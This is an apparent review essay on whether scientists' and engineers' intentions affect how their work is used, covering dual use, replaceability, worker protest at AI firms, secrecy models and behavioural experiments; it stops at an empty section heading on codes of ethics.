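# Do Researchers' Intentions Influence How Their Work Is Used?

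## The question and what would count as an answer

Scientists and engineers often hold firm views about how other people should use what they build, but the actual use only sometimes follows those views. Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb during the Second World War wanted to deter Hitler from using one, but the United States dropped it on Japan after Germany had surrendered. By contrast, end-to-end encryption still works as its designers intended. It scrambles a message so that only the devices at either end can read it, which keeps out everyone else, including governments. In a November 2026 entry on *Government Requests*, its page for publishing legal demands for user data, the messaging service Signal reported a new grand jury subpoena and repeated that it cannot hand over what it never had.

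Downstream use is what others do with a result, tool or system that builders have made. Builders worry about it mainly because so much technology is dual use, meaning that it suits both civilian and military purposes, or both helpful and harmful ones. In *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, the bioethicist Williams-Jones (2026) gives the example of digital contact tracing, which developers built for public health during the COVID-19 pandemic but which also raised fears of long-term surveillance.

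Writers disagree about how broadly "dual use" applies. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* argues that all research is inherently dual use, and criticises biosecurity officials for watching a short list of known dangers on the assumption that good intentions lead to good outcomes. All research may be dual use, but a label that applies to everything can't help a researcher decide which project to worry about. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel asks whether dual use is a property of a technology at all, and argues that several factors together make a good dual-use. This view is more useful here because the builder's choices could be one of those factors.

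### Motive, action and effect

Debates about scientists' responsibility often treat three different claims as one: that researchers have good motives, that they act on those motives, and that their actions change how their work is used. Researchers can have good motives without acting on them, or act on them without changing how the work is used.

People with a strong motive often fail to act on it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project late in 1944, when it became evident that Germany had abandoned its own. Other scientists who had also joined because of the German project stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat attributes this to curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct, hope of saving American lives in the war with Japan, and fear for their careers. Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, describes a senior employee of an AI startup who put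 the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, they answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". One conversation at a party is weak evidence about a profession, though Nielsen had already had several milder versions of it.

A count of published papers gives stronger evidence. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The authors recognised that their work was dual use in 57% of the papers, but reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15%. Among the 31 papers that recognised the problem, 77% reported no concrete countermeasure and 48% reported none of any kind, not even general advice to defenders. The true gap between recognition and mitigation is probably somewhat smaller, because the authors released no code in 43% of the papers, and some of them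 may have withheld it as a precaution without saying so.

Researchers' actions can also fail to change how their work is used. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduces the term "dual-use agency gap" for researchers who carry ethical responsibility for uses they have no practical control over. It argues that the gap exists because the people who do AI research and the people who deploy it work in different places, often in different institutions. A researcher may therefore have no way to contest a military or surveillance use, however aware and willing she is. Williams-Jones reaches a similar conclusion about research in general, that once knowledge moves to a new setting, no single actor oversees what happens to it.

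None of this settles who deserves blame, because whether a researcher influenced how her work was used is a question about causes. She can be to blame for a use that she could not have stopped once the work was out. Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* points out that scientists can often foresee a harmful use they do not intend, and that their lack of intent is not a sufficient defense.

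### Routes from intention to use

A builder's intention can reach the use by six routes, and on each of them somebody else can undo it.

The earliest is the choice of what to work on. A physicist who studies medical isotopes instead of warheads has acted fully on her values, but a colleague who takes up the warhead problem cancels the effect. How easily that happens depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the work if one person refused. The next is withholding results, where the builder does the work but keeps back the paper, the code or the trained model. Anyone who finds the same result independently can undo that, and so can a co-author who decides to publish.

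Limits designed into a technology are sturdier because they do not depend on anyone's continued good behaviour. In a subpoena that Signal made public in March 2026, investigators listed 37 phone numbers and asked only when each account was created and when it last connected. Signal takes this as a sign that investigators have learned how little it can give them. But whoever controls the product, or can command those who do, can still remove the limits. Apple's Advanced Data Protection stores encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read their cloud accounts even under a lawful order. The British government served Apple with a secret notice demanding that it keep the ability to read them, and Apple withdrew the feature for British users, although the encryption had not been broken. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026)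 reports that a tribunal confirmed the notice's existence in November 2026.

Builders can also attach use restrictions, which limit what a customer may do with a technology and are set by contract, licence or company policy. A restriction works only if someone notices a breach and is willing to enforce the terms, so the customer can undo it by ignoring it and the seller by waiving it. Research funders could set conditions too, but they seldom do. *After the Award* (2026) summarises work by Bateyko and Levy, who analysed more than 40,000 American federal funding notices and read 407 that mentioned AI. Agencies promoted AI in these notices but rarely used grant conditions to govern its downstream use. A pledge, which is a public promise not to do, fund or allow certain work, usually has no legal force, and whoever made it can drop it.

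Researchers can also put pressure on their employer or the state through argument, petition or collective action, which political scientists and economists call voice. The executive or minister who receives a petition can refuse it, wait for the pressure to pass, or prepare for the next one. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, reports that large technology companies now sign contracts with clauses that prevent cancellation because of pressure from workers. Where such a clause binds, management may be unable to do what its staff ask even if it agrees with them.

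The last route is to leave, or refuse to join, in protest, which the same scholars call exit. The employer undoes this by hiring someone else. A person who leaves also gives up any influence she had inside, so exit and voice conflict to some degree, though a public resignation can serve as both.

### The counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the builder had acted differently. If an engineer refuses a project, her influence on how the work is used is the difference between how it is used after her refusal and how it would have been used had she agreed. Nobody can observe the second, so every claim of influence rests on an estimate of it, whether or not the person making the claim explains the estimate.

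Sociologists who study protest movements have worked on this problem for decades. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) state in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that a scholar who credits a movement with a result must show that the result would not have occurred without the movement or a specific action it took.

Showing that the protest came before the change does not meet this standard. Imagine that engineers sign a petition against a military contract in April and the company drops the contract in June. The company may already have decided that the contract lost money. The army may have lost interest. Or a newspaper story in March may have prompted both the petition and the cancellation, even if no executive ever read the petition. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, gives a real example of this last pattern. Soule and colleagues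 tested the common assumption that the American women's movement increased legislators' support for women's issues. Using data from 1956 to 1979, they found the link to be spurious, because the growing number of women in paid work had both helped the movement and improved women's status.

A historian who wants to show that a protest influenced a decision, and didn't just come before it, has to find where in the process the protest made a difference. Amenta and colleagues would accept evidence that the challengers changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes that passed it, or the speed and manner in which officials carried it out. Inside a company, the equivalents would be a changed plan or contract term, a reversed decision, or a delayed schedule. Documents written at the time are the best evidence for any of these. Later memories are less reliable, because protesters like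 to think that they mattered and executives rarely like to admit that they gave in.

"Success" is also too coarse a measure. Challengers may miss their stated goal and still win something for the people they speak for, or they may provoke a backlash that leaves those people worse off. Amenta and colleagues add that a group can get what its champions demanded for reasons unrelated to the demand. For technology, six outcomes cover most of what can happen. The table illustrates them with an invented case in which engineers at one firm refuse to build a targeting system for an army.

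| Outcome | What follows the refusal |
|---|---|
| Use prevented | Nobody builds the system, and the army does without it |
| Use delayed | The army gets the same system two years late |
| Use moved to another builder | A rival firm delivers the same system on about the same date |
| Use altered in form | The army gets a version in which a person must approve each strike |
| Use unaffected | The firm reassigns the work and delivers on time |
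| Use made worse | A rival delivers a version with weaker safeguards |

A prevented use and one that moved elsewhere look the same from inside the firm, because in both cases the protesters have won and the contract is gone. Telling them apart requires finding out what the army did next. The classification can also change with time, because a use that is blocked for five years and then goes ahead was only delayed. Delay still counts as influence, and occasionally it is enough, since a weapon that arrives after a war has ended plays no part in it.

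### Which cases survive in the record

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. Rotblat later shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, and the departure is now probably the most famous resignation in science, but at the time almost nobody knew the reason for it. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted on silence, and the agreed story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. If a colleague had left for the same reason, given a similar story and never written a memoir, the history books would not mention it. We can therefore safely say only that Rotblat is the one scientist known to have left for this reason.

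Other quiet refusals leave even less trace, as when a graduate never applies, an engineer asks for a different team, or a professor lets a grant call pass. The same is true of people who had doubts but did the work anyway. Abdalla searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft and found 153, starting from 11,859 articles. Anonymous leaks to the press and passive internal protests, such as petitions, accounted for 33 each. Abdalla concedes that editors' choices distort the count and that the method cannot correct for this. The study's list of possible actions also includes quitting quietly, which newspapers will seldom hear about. Most of the recorded actions had little to do with downstream use. The largest group, 43, concerned pay, benefits and employment status, while 22 were pro-Palestinian or anti-war.

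Researchers then select a second time when they choose what to study. Boag et al. (2022) set out to explain how technology workers build power, and they present three campaigns in detail, all of which succeeded. Studying successful campaigns is a sensible way to learn how a campaign can win, but it can't show how often campaigns win.

A review by Amenta and colleagues gives some indication of how far such choices can mislead. It covered 54 analyses of political movements from leading sociology journals. Of the 24 on the labour, black civil rights and feminist movements, 3 found weak influence or none. Of the 30 on other movements, 13 found weak, no or negative influence. Large movements may really be stronger, so the gap may not all be bias, and a few hundred engineers petitioning their employer differ from a mass movement petitioning a state. Still, anyone who generalised from the famous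 movements would expect too much of the rest. The review also lists military matters among the issues that movements find hardest to shift, which is discouraging for engineers who object to weapons.

Selection can also hide successes, because a weapon that nobody built harms no one and few historians write about it. AI Impacts tries to correct for this with its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone expected to gain a good deal from a technology but gave it up out of concern for harm to others. These cases can show that restraint happens and suggest what made it possible. They can't show how often it happens, because the collection leaves out cases in which people gave in to the temptation.

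### What different kinds of evidence can show

Under theories of replacement and bargaining, a refusal should matter in certain conditions, for instance when successors are scarce or slow to train, but someone still has to check whether a real case meets those conditions. Surveys and experiments examine whether motives lead to action. They measure what technical staff say they would refuse to do and what they do refuse when it costs them money, but not how the employer responds.

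Tracing studies follow papers, patents and released models into later products. They can show that a result was used in a product its author never wanted it used in, which is good evidence that the author's intention failed. They are much weaker evidence that the product would have been different without that author, since its makers might have reached the same result another way.

Historical cases from physics, cryptography and robotics can show the whole path from motive to use, and for the older ones, historians can check archives for what the decision-makers wrote at the time. But there are few of these cases, and they were selected partly because they are famous. Disputes at AI companies are closer to present concerns but harder to interpret, because the contracts are often secret, the participants are still defending their conduct, and how the work is used may still be changing. Laws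 and union agreements show what power staff formally have, but whether that power changes how work is used depends on someone invoking it and on how the employer responds.

For protest movements, Amenta and colleagues recommend comparing a small number of similar movements that ended very differently. The equivalent for technology would be to compare two similar firms that were offered the same military contract, where staff revolted at only one. Such pairs are rare, so most of the evidence is weaker than this.

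## Theory: replacement, bargaining power and timing

An engineer who refuses to build a weapon does not control how others respond. Her employer may hire someone else, a rival firm may take the contract, and her colleagues may refuse too or keep working. Theories of influence differ mainly in which of these responses they examine.

### The argument that refusing changes nothing

The replaceability argument starts from the observation that attractive careers have more applicants than posts. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired the next candidate, who might have saved nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. The same subtraction applies to harm. An engineer who joins an oil company adds only the emissions beyond what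 the company would have produced with someone else in her job.

In its strongest form, the argument implies that conscientious people can make things worse by refusing harmful work. Someone who hesitates to join an oil company probably cares more about the climate than the person who would take her place, so she might do the job in a less harmful way. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and spent the money saving 1,200 Jews. MacAskill puts the arms industry among the careers that this reasoning can justify, though not contract killing or guarding a concentration camp. But Schindler was in charge of the factories, whereas a junior engineer who worked slowly on purpose would probably lose her job, and her colleagues would correct her designs.

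The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a similar case in 1973. George, who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job making them and learns that a more zealous candidate will take it if he declines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* warns against reading the story as a simple proof that George should refuse. Williams objected to reasoning that treats George as a device for producing good outcomes and ignores that the action would be his own. George may thus have a good reason to refuse even if refusing changes nothing, so such a reason is not evidence that refusing works.

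### How much of a worker the market replaces

MacAskill's subtraction assumes that the employer fills the post, but the employer may not. When one person withdraws from a labour market, workers become scarcer and the wage rises slightly. The higher wage draws in some people from other jobs and leads employers to cut some posts. The size of each effect depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when the wage rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers cut jobs in response to the same rise.

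Suppose that 1,000 people do a certain kind of work and one withdraws. If the wage then rises by *x* per cent, 10*sx* new workers arrive and employers cut 10*dx* jobs. The market settles when the two together account for the one missing worker, so 10*sx* + 10*dx* = 1. Employment falls only by the jobs that employers cut, which gives

fall in employment = *d* / (*s* + *d*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *d* = 0.5 and *s* = 2. The wage then rises by 0.04%, newcomers replace 0.8 of the worker who withdraws, and employment falls by 0.2 of a worker. If *s* is 0.25 instead, newcomers are harder to attract, and employment falls by 0.67 of a worker. These fractions are averages over many refusals. No employer notices a wage change of 0.04%, but employers do notice when a thousand people withdraw, and each person accounts for a thousandth of that effect.

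80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, commissioned an analysis of the reverse case, in which one person joins a market. The charity's *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* concludes that she adds between zero and one job, and exactly half a job if the two elasticities are equal. She adds none where regulators fix the number of posts, as with places to train as a barrister in Britain. She adds a whole job where employers can't find enough suitable people. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that hires everyone who is good enough, so a person who stays away leaves it one employee short. A commenter objected that such a firm still has to decide what "good enough" means, and will lower its standard if people leave the industry. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, also replying to Kuhn, put the usual figure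 at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

That range is wide because economists seldom know the elasticities for a particular occupation. One study estimated the elasticity of the supply of nurses to a single hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and a later one estimated only 0.1. If *d* were 0.5, a refusal would be worth 0.12 of a worker at the highest of these estimates and 0.83 at the lowest. The elasticities for AI researchers are no clearer. Their skills are rare, which suggests a low *s*, but *d* may also be low because companies that sell the products of expertise can't easily do without experts. The result depends on the ratio of *s* to *d*.

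### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all workers as equally good. If the person who refuses would have done twice as much as her replacement, the employer loses half of her output even when it fills the post at once. The formula also counts jobs, but downstream use depends on how much work gets done. A company that could automate research might employ one fewer researcher and still get the same work done.

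Delay is a larger omission, because the elasticities describe a market that has had time to adjust. A doctorate in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States, so a shortage of specialists can last for years. In the first months after a refusal, *s* might be only 0.05. With *d* still at 0.5, employment would fall by 0.91, making the engineer almost irreplaceable during those months. A refusal may therefore delay a project even if it can't prevent it.

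A refusal can also influence other people's choices. If each person who refuses persuades an average of half a person more to refuse, one refusal eventually leads to two in total. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) raises the opposite possibility, that taking a harmful job encourages others to take one. It adds that the displaced candidate goes on to work somewhere else, with effects that are hard to trace. If an objector takes a weapons job to limit the harm it does, the more zealous candidate she displaced may join another weapons firm.

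In the same post, 80,000 Hours apologised for having presented a misleadingly simple view in its early days, when it sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is close to zero and used this as a partial defence of harmful careers. It still holds that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but says that nobody knows how much smaller without studying the particular job. Even if the true impact is half of what it appears to be, a very harmful job still does a lot of harm.

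### Why one publisher defeats secrecy

The replacement problem is worse for researchers who withhold a discovery, because the result becomes public as soon as anyone publishes it. Suppose ten teams have each made the same dangerous discovery, and each is 90% likely to stay silent, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the discovery has about a 65% chance of getting out.

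One team's silence still keeps the result secret if the other nine teams also stay silent, which happens with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. With fifty teams in the field, the probability drops below 1%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that secrets can escape in this way even if everyone is trying to do good. In its model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action, such as publishing, with some random error, and the most optimistic person in effect decides for everybody. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When the harm is about as large as a typical error, this chance reaches roughly one half with only four people. The paper gives the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s,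 probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, who believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, worked out the mechanism and published it.

These calculations assume that people decide independently. If the ten teams instead made one joint decision, with the same 90% chance of choosing silence, and all kept to it, the secret would be safe 90% of the time. An agreement among teams, like the one some physicists sought in 1939, can protect a secret much better than separate good intentions, as long as every team that could make the discovery joins it.

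Bostrom and colleagues point out that, by contrast, any single member can block a project that needs everyone's cooperation, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto. Few researchers have that power, since a weapons programme rarely needs the consent of every expert who could contribute.

### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms "exit" and "voice" in the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. One of its examples is the Nigerian railways, which performed poorly despite competition from trucks. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts Hirschman's explanation. The businesses that shipped cargo had the most reason to complain and might have forced the railways to improve, but they had quickly switched to trucks. The managers didn't much mind losing the revenue because the government owned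 and subsidised the railways. In an extract published later, Hirschman (1994) describes voice as "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members leave.

The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose 40 of its 400 researchers strongly oppose a military contract, and 30 of them resign. The company replaces them with people who knew about the contract when they applied. The next petition starts with 10 committed organisers instead of 40, and management faces less opposition than before the resignations.

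Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is the attachment that leads people to stay and try to improve an organisation they could leave. It works less simply among employees than among customers. Managers have authority over employees and may treat a critic as a troublemaker, so a loyal employee may decide to say nothing.

Exit can strengthen voice. Managers pay attention to a petition partly because its signers could leave, so a believable threat to resign may achieve more than resigning does. Departures can also prompt those who remain to speak up. Hirschman returned to the theory in 1993 to explain the fall of East Germany, where mass emigration in 1989 had led people who wanted to stay to protest. A resignation seems more likely to have this effect if colleagues know why the person left, which is some reason to prefer a public departure to a quiet one.

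### Belfield's account of AI activism

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) offers two explanations for why AI researchers had won several disputes over the previous six years, including the one that led Google to let a Pentagon contract lapse in 2018. The first is that researchers form an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about how their field works, and who persuade governments through their expertise. The second is that they had bargaining power as workers. Their employers needed them badly enough to pay specialists with little or no industry experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so they had good reason to avoid a quarrel. For each explanation, Belfield took five conditions for success from earlier scholars and judged how well AI researchers met them.

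| Explanation | Condition for success | Belfield's judgement in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert community | The issue is uncertain and prominent | Favourable, though the novelty will fade |
| Expert community | Experts have access to decision-makers | Favourable and likely to last |
| Expert community | Good data exist, and the experts' aims fit existing institutions | Mostly favourable, but no data on harm from autonomous weapons |
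| Expert community | Experts act at an early or technical stage | Favourable, but harder as debates settle |
| Expert community | Experts are credible and more united than their opponents | Fairly favourable, with future unity in doubt |
| Worker bargaining | Products need constant upkeep and public goodwill | Favourable and unlikely to change much |
| Worker bargaining | The structure of bargaining helps workers | Unfavourable: few unions, many non-disclosure agreements |
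| Worker bargaining | Production depends on highly skilled staff | Favourable, perhaps slightly less so in future |
| Worker bargaining | Demand for staff exceeds supply | Favourable, with the future balance unknown |
| Worker bargaining | Staff are committed to acting together | Fairly favourable, with the future unknown |

Belfield forecast that the window of influence might shrink but was unlikely to close. This depended on whether the supply of AI researchers would catch up with demand, and whether a larger community would stay as united as a small one whose members met at the same conferences. Even the supply in 2020 was hard to judge, because estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from 22,400 to 300,000.

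The window for AI workers to influence how their work is used seems to have shrunk. Building on Belfield's work, Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, finds that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened in recent years, while the large AI companies have taken on more military work. Reis relies on Abdalla's study and on reports from outside the academic literature, so this is more an informed impression than a measurement. The window has not closed, since some staff at AI companies still resigned publicly over AI risk in 2026.

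Belfield was probably too optimistic about the companies' products. He expected Google to be easier to influence than Palantir, a data-analysis company, because Google depends on the public and Palantir on a few large clients. As AI companies build more systems for governments, they become more like Palantir in this respect. Bargaining conditions have also become less favourable where contracts contain the no-cancellation clauses that Abdalla describes.

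It's harder to say why resistance declined. Staff may have lost leverage, they may object less to military work than they did in 2018, or companies may have hired people who never objected. There should be protests that fail if staff have lost leverage, but few protests at all if staff object less.

The frameworks are difficult to test. Belfield mentions less successful campaigns against contracts with American immigration agencies, but doesn't identify which of the ten conditions they lacked. With so many conditions and so few cases, almost any result would fit. Belfield also suggests that employees hold something like a veto, because military AI needs the agreement of the government, the company's management and the staff. The replaceability argument shows that this veto is fragile, because staff hold it only while their employer can't replace them, and it stops the government only if no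 other company will do the work.

### Timing and the Collingridge dilemma

Belfield's point that experts have most influence at an early stage has an older, less comfortable counterpart in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people can change a technology cheaply when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and customers rely on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

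Belfield notes, for example, that campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons had no figures on humanitarian harm, and would have none until armies used the weapons. By then, armies would have bought them, trained soldiers to use them and planned around them. A researcher faces the same problem on a smaller scale. She can drop a project in its first week without much trouble, but at that point she is mostly guessing how it will be used.

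Collingridge advised choosing technologies and making decisions that people can reverse later. The dilemma may also be milder in a field that changes quickly. Belfield expected breakthroughs to keep raising new policy problems, and each one gives researchers another early stage in which to act. That helps less if the contracts and customers carry over from one system to the next.

### Whether designers or users decide

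Acting early helps only if the designer's choice survives in the finished product. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by Langdon Winner, makes the best-known case that it can. Its most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to the story, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black passengers who depended on buses to reach the beaches. If so, the bridges would have kept those passengers away for decades without further effort from Moses. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because the rules already kept buses off those roads. Winner also made the stronger claim that some technologies require a certain kind of politics whatever their designers want. A state that owns atomic bombs, for instance, needs a strict chain of command to control them.

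Reis similarly argues that human choices shape a technology at every stage of its design and that AI systems take on the values of the people who build them.

Other scholars think users matter more. The historian Ronald Kline and the sociologist Trevor Pinch described how American farmers in the early twentieth century jacked up their cars and used the engines to run washing machines and farm equipment. States can also override a design, as the British government did with Apple's encrypted backups.

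Both sides have examples because some designs are harder to get around than others. A farmer needed only a jack and a belt to turn a car into a source of power, but investigators can't get old messages from Signal however much money or effort they put in. A designer's intention should therefore last longest where it is hardest to work around.

### Predictions

Taken together, these theories make several predictions that the historical and recent cases could contradict:

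- Refusals should matter most where few people have the necessary skill and training takes years, and they should delay a use more often than they prevent it. If employers quickly found equally good replacements for rare specialists, this would be wrong.
- Secrecy should last among a few teams that have an agreement, and fail among many that don't.
- Staff should win more often when they act together and their employer can't quickly replace them. If easily replaced staff win just as often, then persuasion or bad publicity probably matters more than leverage.
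- When the most concerned people leave, later protests at the same employer should be weaker, unless the departures move colleagues to act.
- Objections should achieve more before a company has signed a contract or settled a design than afterwards.
- Where a government can choose among several suppliers, a successful protest at one of them should usually move the work to another.
- Limits built into a design should outlast promises about its use, except where a state can force the company to remove them.

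## Experiments and surveys on whether technical staff act on their values

The theories above start with someone who refuses, but whether people refuse depends partly on whether they think someone would replace them. An engineer who expects a colleague to do the work anyway has less reason to give up her salary over it. Economists call this reasoning ("if I don't do it, someone else will") the replacement excuse. They can test it in a laboratory by varying how much one person's refusal affects the outcome and counting how many people refuse.

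### The replacement excuse

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to let healthy mice die. Before choosing, the participants watched a video of mice being gassed. Then 124 of them each decided alone whether one mouse would die, and the other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Group members chose at the same time, and each one who agreed to the killing received €10. All eight mice died if even one person agreed, so refusing saved them only if the other seven people refused too. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

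When people decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% in groups, where all the mice died. The excuse of being in a group seems to have swayed about one person in eight, although the evidence for this difference is not overwhelming (*p* = 0.04).

The difference between how people behaved in groups and how they behaved alone had almost no effect on how many mice were killed. If people in groups had refused at the same 54% rate as people deciding alone, all eight members of a group would have refused only about 0.7% of the time (0.54⁸). Because one member's agreement was enough, nearly every group would still have killed its mice. Similarly, when many research teams share a secret, one of them usually reveals it.

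Falk and colleagues explain the choice with a simple model. Let *c* be how bad a person would feel about the deaths, measured in units of the satisfaction she gets from €10, and let *p* be the chance she gives to the other seven all refusing. If she takes the money, she ends up with 1 − *c*. If she refuses, she ends up with zero when the others also refuse and −*c* when any of them doesn't, which averages −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is at least as good for her when

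*c* × *p* ≤ 1.

Suppose she would need €40 to accept the deaths of eight mice, so *c* = 4. She refuses if she thinks there is more than a 25% chance that her refusal will save them, and otherwise takes the money. Falk and colleagues estimated from the participants' choices and stated beliefs that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if each had decided alone, so the rule produced an outcome that most of the group would have rejected.

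The less likely participants thought it was that their refusal would matter, the more likely they were to take the money, which fits the model. But 17.9% of those who were certain that refusing would change nothing still refused, as Williams thought George might have good reason to do.

Another experiment with 481 new participants replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Each person could keep €10 or give it up so that the charity received €15. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everyone gave up the money and nothing if anyone kept it. Members of some groups chose simultaneously, while members of others chose in turn and could see earlier choices.

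| Setting | Share who took the money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, deciding alone | 46.0% | 46.0% of the mice died |
| Mice, in groups of eight | 58.6% | All the mice died |
| Charity, deciding alone | 39.7% | The charity received the other 60.3% of the donations |
| Charity, in groups, all at once | 58.3% | No group donated |
| Charity, in groups, one after another | 72.1% | 2 of 30 groups donated |

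Participants then unexpectedly had to choose again. People who decided alone behaved almost exactly as before, but in the groups that chose simultaneously, the share who took the money rose by 12.5 percentage points after members learned that somebody in their group had already destroyed the first donation. Before that, they had greatly overestimated their influence. The true chance that all seven other members would give up the money was about 0.2%.

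The change was largest among people who had to choose first in their group. In the first round, 43.3% of them took the money, about the same as among people deciding alone. In the second, 76.7% did. Many had turned down the money and then learned that someone who chose later had made their sacrifice pointless. An engineer might learn a similar lesson if her company drops a military contract and a rival picks it up. But she would risk far more than €10, and her colleagues would know what she had done, so the percentages from Bonn can't predict how many engineers would refuse.

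Given these results, the belief that others will take the money is partly self-fulfilling, because each person who takes it for that reason gives everyone else more reason to do the same.

The excuse may work less well for some kinds of harm. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper on a series of similar experiments, reported that people did not use the excuse where a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Where no such norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else might do so anyway. The published version, by Bartling and Özdemir (2023), describes the data only as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

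In the mouse experiment, nearly half of the participants killed a healthy animal for €10 when the decision was theirs alone. Most people would probably say that this is wrong, but the norm can't have been very strong, so the experiment is a weaker counterexample than it looks. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, engineers should find the excuse least tempting for work that their profession already condemns, such as chemical weapons, and most tempting where the profession disagrees, as it does about much military software. The norm may also weaken as people use the excuse. In a recent experiment on consumers, Danzer and Holzmann found that such excuses changed participants' beliefs about how common selfish behaviour was and how acceptable other people found it.

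### Who takes work that others avoid

Participants in Bonn could not choose another employer. In a real labour market, people who object to an industry can apply elsewhere, so the industry has to recruit from those who object less. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, looked for signs of this in Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016. They asked 177 students to rate the morality of various industries, including gambling, tobacco, weapons and lending, and compared the ratings with wages in those industries.

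Because they had picked these industries themselves, they repeated the exercise with 50 industries chosen by research assistants who didn't know what the study was about. This time, students and a broadly representative sample of 303 people rated the industries. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7.4% to 14.8% more, depending on the industries and the raters. These figures allow for differences in age, experience, managerial duties and several other characteristics.

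Part of the premium could still have other causes. Lending, for example, may pay well for reasons unrelated to its reputation. But if all of the premium reflects people's reluctance, we can use it to estimate roughly what that reluctance achieves. Under the earlier assumption that employers cut 0.5% of jobs for each 1% rise in wages, an industry that had to pay a 10% premium would employ about 5% fewer people and still do most of the same work.

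To test whether immorality itself can raise wages, Schneider and colleagues created a small labour market in a laboratory. Six participants at a time competed over 15 rounds for jobs at firms run by a computer. The job was to advise a client on which of ten options to choose. The clients were real people whom the researchers recruited later. In some markets, the adviser had to recommend an option that was good for the client and for UNICEF. In others, the adviser had to recommend the only bad option and call it the best. If the client chose it, the client earned nothing and UNICEF lost enough money to treat one child for malaria. Clients followed the advice 84% of the time.

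The two jobs took the same effort, but wages for the dishonest one were higher throughout. Before the market opened, participants played a game in which they could lie for money at someone else's expense. Those who were more willing to lie got more of the dishonest jobs, but no more of the honest ones. In a survey about real employers, Schneider and colleagues also found that people with fewer scruples were more willing to work for firms and industries that others considered immoral.

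This kind of sorting could explain some of the apparent decline in protest at AI companies. Schneider and colleagues did not study AI companies, but they mention anecdotal evidence that reputation affects recruitment in technology too: Facebook reportedly struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of its users. Protest could also have declined because staff who still objected had become afraid to speak.

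Their next experiment tested MacAskill's idea that a conscientious person might do more good by taking a harmful job than by leaving it to someone worse. The researchers fixed the number of jobs, so nobody could reduce the total harm by staying away. But anyone who got a harmful job could give up some of their pay to make it less harmful. The more moral participants avoided these jobs, although people who cared only about results should have wanted them as much as beneficial ones. These participants seem to have cared about not being involved, even when taking part would have let them do some good.

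People who took the harmful jobs paid to reduce the harm more often than people in beneficial jobs paid to increase the benefit, even though they had shown less concern for morality beforehand. Their higher wages may have made it easier to be generous, and Schneider and colleagues found some evidence for this. So the people who replace objectors will not necessarily do as much harm as they can.

The experiment can't show how replaceable a real engineer is, because the researchers set that themselves when they fixed the number of jobs. Falk and colleagues did something similar by letting one person kill all the mice. Both experiments show how people behave when refusal has little or no effect. No laboratory experiment can show whether refusal has an effect at a particular company.

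### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

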